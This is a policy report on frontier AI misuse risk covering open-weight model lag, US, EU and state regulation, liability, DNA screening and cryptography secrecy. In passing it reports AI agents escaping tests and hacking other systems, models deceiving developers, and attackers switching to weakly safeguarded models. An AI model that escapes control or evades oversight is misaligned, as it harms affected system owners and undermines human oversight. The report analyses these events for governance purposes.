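Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. He used general benchmark scores. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's July estimate of four to seven.

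Open models can therefore be close to the leading models in general ability but further behind in hacking. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of six and a half months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open models can.

Neither estimate is very informative about biology. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model hardly lagged the company's leading closed model, scoring 1.2 percentage points lower. The best models in the comparison, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. As the laboratory trial of novices showed, though, such scores don't translate directly into practical success.

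An open model that lags behind the best models can still be dangerous, because attackers don't need the best model if a weaker one already has a dangerous ability. When Anthropic tested open models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks, they typically performed between its mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos models, often well enough to cause concern.

### What the lag buys

Until open models catch up, defenders have months to find and fix flaws with tools that most attackers lack. How much this helps depends on how quickly they install the fixes. Under the earlier patching model, if half of the remaining vulnerable systems are patched each month, fewer than 2% are still exposed after six months. If patching half of them takes a year, about 71% are still exposed after six months. Attackers can also use the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing found in a month if the owners of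 the affected systems don't fix them.

Casper expects an open model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol around Christmas 2026, about six months after Mythos 5 came out. He thinks temporary disruption may follow. This delay is less useful to defenders against biological threats, because a country can hardly improve its pandemic defences in six months, while developers can fix a browser several times in that period.

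### The case for openness

The features that make open models hard to control also make them useful. Zhang cites five differences between open and closed models: more people can access open models, users can customise them more easily and run them on their own machines, and developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. A hospital that runs an open model locally can keep patients' records off another company's servers. Safety researchers can study and change the model's internal workings, which few developers of closed models allow outsiders to do.

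Openness also spreads power beyond a few companies and the governments that regulate them. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, customers lost access to it through no fault of their own. Hugging Face had an alternative when Claude refused to help it, because Z.ai's GLM models can be downloaded.

Supporters of open models argue that wider access lets more people look for flaws and improve defences. Zhang doubts that this advantage will last in cybersecurity, partly because defenders can't yet fully trust AI tools in their most important systems. But open models don't all have to be at the frontier to be useful. A hospital may be well served by a model that is poor at hacking, so the case for releasing that model's weights is much stronger than it is for Mythos.

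### Which model will the first major attacker use?

Casper, Kamachee and colleagues addressed this question in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out which decisions led to it. The researchers made nine predictions that events could prove wrong. They defined a major terrorist attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

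Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He reasons that a company using all available protections can make a closed model very, though not perfectly, secure against persistent misuse. An attacker would then look for an easier option. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards vary greatly between companies and types of risk, so attackers blocked by one model may well get help from another.

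The prediction covers a large share of the world's models, so it is more likely to be right than wrong. It is still useful because it implies that improving the worst-protected models will do more to prevent an attack than strengthening the best-protected one. The filter failure complicates this, because a company may have excellent safeguards on its public product and none on another route to the same model.

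Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic reported in September involved the heavily protected Fable or the restricted Mythos, and that case was distillation. This fits Casper's view, but Anthropic can observe only its own services. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company, so investigators might not learn which model an attacker used until they seize the machine.

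## What do governments require, and what should they require?

Companies designed most of the safeguards described so far and can change them. Governments have begun to add requirements, but several are voluntary and many of the binding ones concern only what a company must disclose. They also differ in whether they cover what a model can do, how it behaves, or both:

| Measure | Force | Capability | Behaviour |
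|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Hacking only | Not covered |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Cyber, biological, chemical | Alignment, unintended hacking |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law, plus a voluntary code for complying | CBRN, cyber, manipulation | Loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Help with CBRN weapons | Unsupervised cyberattacks and other crimes, evading control |
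| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's |

In September 2026, six companies signed a pledge called the Accord. It commits them to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could hack. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies build classified tests of hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The head of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases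 the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government.

This part of the order does not authorise a licence requirement or compulsory approval before release. It also doesn't mention biological or nuclear capability, or how a model behaves, so a model that could replace a leading virologist but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

An earlier draft had a 90-day review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could fit it into their other preparations for a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also said the framework was for models with a real jump in hacking ability, not for every new version. Thirty days is long enough to run a model through a simulated network many times, but too short to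 repeat the eight-week laboratory trial of biology novices.

The order is less voluntary than it looks. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute points out that a developer who declines to hand over its model still can't refuse the label, or see or contest the test behind it. The government also has stronger powers outside the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

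Specialists at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mostly welcomed the order but wanted it to cover more. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* recommends adding CBRN weapons and automated AI research to the benchmark, and covering models that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release, so a process built around release dates might have missed that model.

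### How the order has worked so far

The administration finished the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), then told a handful of companies that it would not publish it. Firms that were not briefed might stay out because they didn't know what they would be joining (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right was by then asking for it to be published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

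Governments have good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because knowing how long a review lasts or how to appeal wouldn't help anyone pass the tests or carry out an attack.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that because the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models cross it, nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, and publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The agencies would keep the final decision.

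The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government launched in July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to the software's makers (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). By late October it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first.

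### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add smaller models. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Signatories must assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

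Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). It may soon use those powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped tests and hacked other systems.

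Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act doesn't cover tests a developer runs with a model's safeguards off, because the Act exempts research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). The summer's break-ins happened during such tests. If the lawyers are right, the strongest AI law in force covers a model once customers can use it with its safeguards on, but not while the developer is testing it with them off.

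Training compute is a convenient trigger for regulation, but a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could then be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 10²⁵ in three years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also objects that compute thresholds determine what a developer must do but largely leave open who may then obtain the capability.

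### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

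- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition covers a model that helps someone with a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out largely unsupervised. A billion-dollar break-in by a gang that closely directs Claude might therefore fall outside it. The law also excludes information that is already publicly available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't claim this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

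California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer generally counts only if it happens outside tests designed to elicit deception. Nobody was hurt in the summer's break-ins, so developers might not have to report similar ones. The European code captures near misses better because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

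New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and can face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers nationwide to manage risks internally and undergo outside evaluation.

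### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June and later turned it into a draft bill, which it circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but no agency could halt it on its own. The risk would have to be near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

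The best argument for going through a court is that an agency able to block any model on its own judgement could punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety, while a judge would at least require evidence. Anthropic's experience in 2026 illustrates the concern. In March the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk during a contract dispute, and in June the government restricted exports of its newest models. Court review would benefit Anthropic, but also its competitors.

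Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Their criticism seems reasonable on the standard of proof, because the draft would require the government to have far better evidence to stop a model than companies have used to restrict their own. Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI on Astra, before either had shown that its model was dangerous.

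The draft is also less strict than Anthropic's June framework. One option in the framework was to let an agency stop a company from releasing further models if the company had skipped an evaluation or an evaluation had found a significant risk. The draft would only register evaluators, whereas the framework suggested exploring whether to license them and assign them to companies at random, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

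The framework opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules matched its strongest measures. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure and evaluation, though Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Neither document lists nuclear weapons among the main risks, so a broad override could also weaken California's requirement to assess that risk.

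### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes rules for AI modeled on those for other dangerous technologies. The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Within six months, federal agencies would write a similar scale for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. They would check the scale against real incidents. Examiners would work inside the AI companies, as federal examiners do at large banks.

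A shared scale would prevent developers from choosing their own levels. That would deal with the problem described earlier, in which three developers each drop their safeguards because a rival has. Resident examiners might also find faults that nobody outside knows to look for. Testers attacking Anthropic's public product could not have discovered that the biological filters were off for its contractors, but an examiner with a list of every route to the model could have.

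AI models are harder to classify by hazard than nuclear facilities or biological laboratories. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. A laboratory's biosafety level depends on known organisms and what people do with them. A model's hazard also depends on its user's skill and software, as AISI found when it improved one model's scaffold. An examiner would therefore have to estimate what a model could do with future tools, and reassess models already in use. Few people are qualified for this work, and AI companies pay them well, which makes it hard for governments to hire them.

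### Licences and liability

A licence would let the government block a model before release, rather than ask a court to act once the danger is near. In June OpenAI called for mandatory testing by the US institute and independent audits, which comes close to a licence but may not amount to one. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* objects that compulsory review favours large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

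How much a developer loses by waiting depends on the length of the review. In December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed ones, so a 90-day review could use up a developer's whole lead in released models, and a 30-day review would use up a third of it. The real loss would be smaller because the developer can keep working on its next model during the review. A more serious weakness of these reviews is that an official who must certify a model as safe, like a company's testers, can rarely show that the model lacks an ability.

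Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. The government wouldn't have to decide in advance which safeguard is best, because the company would have its own reason to find out. This works well for harms that are common and not too large. For a catastrophe it works badly:

developer's expected payment = chance of harm × chance that a court holds it responsible × the smaller of the loss and what it can pay.

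If an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, the risk costs society an expected $100 million a year. If the victims have a 50% chance of winning in court and can collect only $10 billion from the developer, the developer expects to pay just $5 million a year. Compulsory insurance would help. American nuclear plant operators must carry it, and if an accident exceeds one operator's cover, they must share the additional costs up to a legal limit. But insurers can price nuclear accidents using decades of operating records, which they don't have for AI.

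The November framework also points to a gap in defence, where legal protections written for military equipment can shield AI companies from liability when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk. Under Anthropic's June framework, complying with federal rules would not by itself protect a company from state lawsuits, so companies would still have some reason to do more than those rules require.

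### Limits on open models

A mistake in an open-weight release can't be undone, so there is a case for stricter testing beforehand. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, lists "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" among the missing protections. It also lists legal powers to access models and to stop them. Britain has neither power, although its institute tests some models by agreement with their makers.

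A narrow rule would do the least damage. It could require a developer to retrain its model the way an attacker would, measure what the altered version can do, and withhold the weights only if that version added severe risk. Most open models would pass this test, including those a hospital might run.

Even so, such a rule applies only to developers the government can regulate. The leading open model comes from China. If the United States stopped its own companies from releasing comparable models, attackers could still download the Chinese one, and American researchers and small firms would become more dependent on it. A national limit is most useful before any country's open models have the capability it restricts.

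### Defences downstream of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream of the model, where an attack would do harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. But the email provider can see that a suspicious sender is writing to thousands of people, and the browser can block a fake login page. These defences work no matter which model or person wrote the email.

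Writing from an engineer's point of view, Rescorla (2026) similarly concludes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, since they can turn to open models. The evidence on how quickly open models catch up supports him. Safeguards on a closed model delay an attacker by some months. After that, the outcome depends on defences outside the model.

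But Rescorla also thinks that cybersecurity currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. Thousands of hospitals, water companies and software volunteers are responsible for downstream defences, and many lack money or staff. In biology, downstream defences may take years to build and may fail after a pathogen has begun to spread. It would be reckless to remove a filter because a vaccine factory would be a better defence if the factory hasn't been built. Anthropic's framework combines both approaches, with one half covering duties for developers and the other public investment. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about where to spend additional money than about whether to keep existing safeguards.

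### Cybersecurity: early access and repair

Giving defenders early access makes sense for cyberattacks because the same ability that helps attackers exploit a weakness can help defenders remove it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a possibly short period in which defenders have the better tools. The paper proposes requiring developers, the companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control.

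However, the bottleneck is now handling reports of flaws rather than finding them, and more early access would add to the backlog. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it was getting roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. If a team can handle 50 reports a month and receives 70, it has 240 waiting after a year, any of which might be serious.

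MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said most flaws can "be safely ignored". He wants proof that a flaw is exploitable before he tells anyone to act, and would start with systems that face the internet. Sorting reports of flaws is therefore at least as useful as producing more of them, and is the part of Gold Eagle's job most likely to help.

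Hurried repairs can also cause problems. In November an internal NSA communications system went down while the agency was patching a flaw found with heavy use of AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Other outages that week had no proven connection with AI. CISA, which is responsible for helping other organizations with cybersecurity, has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump took office.

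Anthropic's framework proposes funding the agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports as it does now, each within seven days. It also proposes binding schedules for patching critical infrastructure. Without funding, these schedules would mainly penalise the small operators they are meant to protect. The framework would also fund engineers to work with water companies, regional hospitals and other operators that can't afford to defend themselves. This addresses a warning from Jam Kraprayoon, one of the specialists in Rosen and O'Brien, that giving such organisations a powerful model won't by itself make them safer.

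### Biology: DNA orders and vetted researchers

Early access helps less in biology, where it is better to intervene when someone buys synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published sequence will probably buy pieces of it from a company that makes DNA to order. In synthesis screening, the company compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening applies regardless of which model advised the customer, or whether any did.

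Screening DNA orders fails if a few suppliers don't do it. If 90% of suppliers screen perfectly, a buyer who tries ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one that doesn't. In an experiment by Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Under a framework that the Biden administration issued in 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework in 2025. A rule tied to federal grants doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Anthropic's framework would require screening by every supplier, and by makers of the benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

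AI also makes screening harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. The agents in *ABC-Bench* could also design DNA to get past screening. Governments would have to fund regular software updates and test suppliers by placing disguised orders.

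Vetting restricts researchers, but it can also help them. The United States already runs background checks on people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. If such a check also counted towards unrestricted access to a model, a virologist wouldn't have to persuade each AI company separately, and the companies could filter more strictly for everyone else. Vetting wouldn't stop a scientist in a state weapons programme, who would pass their own government's check.

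### Nuclear security: materials and classified tests

Controlling nuclear material is still the strongest protection against a nuclear weapon, and it doesn't depend on predicting what models can do. Governments can replace highly enriched uranium in research reactors with fuel that can't be used in a bomb, pay for guards and inspectors, and track radioactive sources in hospitals. Early access to a model helps defenders much less here than in cybersecurity, because they can't make stolen plutonium harmless the way they can patch vulnerable software.

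Governments should test whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. California requires large developers to assess whether a model could give expert-level help with this, but a company can't fully judge that without classified information it isn't allowed to hold. The federal government can, through the weapons laboratories that worked on Claude. Executive Order 14409 already provides for classified testing, so adding a nuclear benchmark would require amending the order and bringing in Energy Department staff, but not creating a new institution. The results would mostly stay secret, but officials could publish whether they had tested a model and whether it needed further safeguards.

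### Keeping a capability secret

A dispute in December 2026 also raised the question of secrecy in cybersecurity. The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

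Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually tell the maker, wait for a fix and then publish. An encryption method has no single maker they can tell about a weakness. Banks, phones and government archives may all use the method, and replacing it can take years. Even announcing that a model has found a weakness in a named method would show attackers where to look. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they work out how to exploit the weakness. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger here than for an unpublished review procedure.

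Keeping an attack technique secret has worked before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers while designing the Data Encryption Standard. They strengthened the standard against it and, at the NSA's request, didn't publish the technique. Academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. But IBM had already used the technique to fix its cipher, and few people could find it independently.

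Now the necessary skill comes with a model, and other companies have similar models. Suppose five other groups each have a 30% chance of finding the same weakness within a year. The chance that none of them does is

0.7⁵ = 17%.

Secrecy will probably protect the method for less than a year, which is too short if replacing it takes five. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

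The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that endangers American users can be valuable to it. The government shouldn't leave the decision to the NSA alone. A small group that included NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, and outside cryptographers with clearance could see the finding, set a date for telling the owners of affected systems, and require a reason for any extension. Pausing the research would be harder to justify than delaying publication, because the same work may be needed to find a replacement that resists the attack.

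### Prospects for international agreement

Scientists from rival countries already agree on a good deal. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes members from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, alongside Americans, Canadians and a representative of the leading companies' industry body. Official Chinese guidance has moved in the same direction. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns in its preface of automated, large-scale cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

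Governments have gone less far. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. In November, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

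Compliance with a treaty limiting dangerous AI capabilities would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model is a file that a government can copy and hide, and its abilities depend on how users prompt it and what tools they give it. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it by running a secret weapons program, Biopreparat. Offensive hacking is even less suited to a treaty, because states routinely use it to spy on one another and don't want to stop.

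Governments are more likely to agree on preventing harms that benefit none of them. Neither the United States nor China wants a terrorist group to order the DNA for a virus, or an escaped AI agent to start a crisis that each blames on the other. Both would benefit from common rules for screening DNA orders, and each could test the other's suppliers by placing orders. Both would also benefit from warning each other promptly when an agent breaks into foreign systems without instructions. Neither measure would require a country to reveal its best model.

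Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that the United Nations has urged countries to work towards a common framework for managing AI risks. Britain has a more specific plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he has indicated these principles should come before a British AI law. The drawback is that Britain will be asking other governments to accept independent checks that it doesn't yet require at home.
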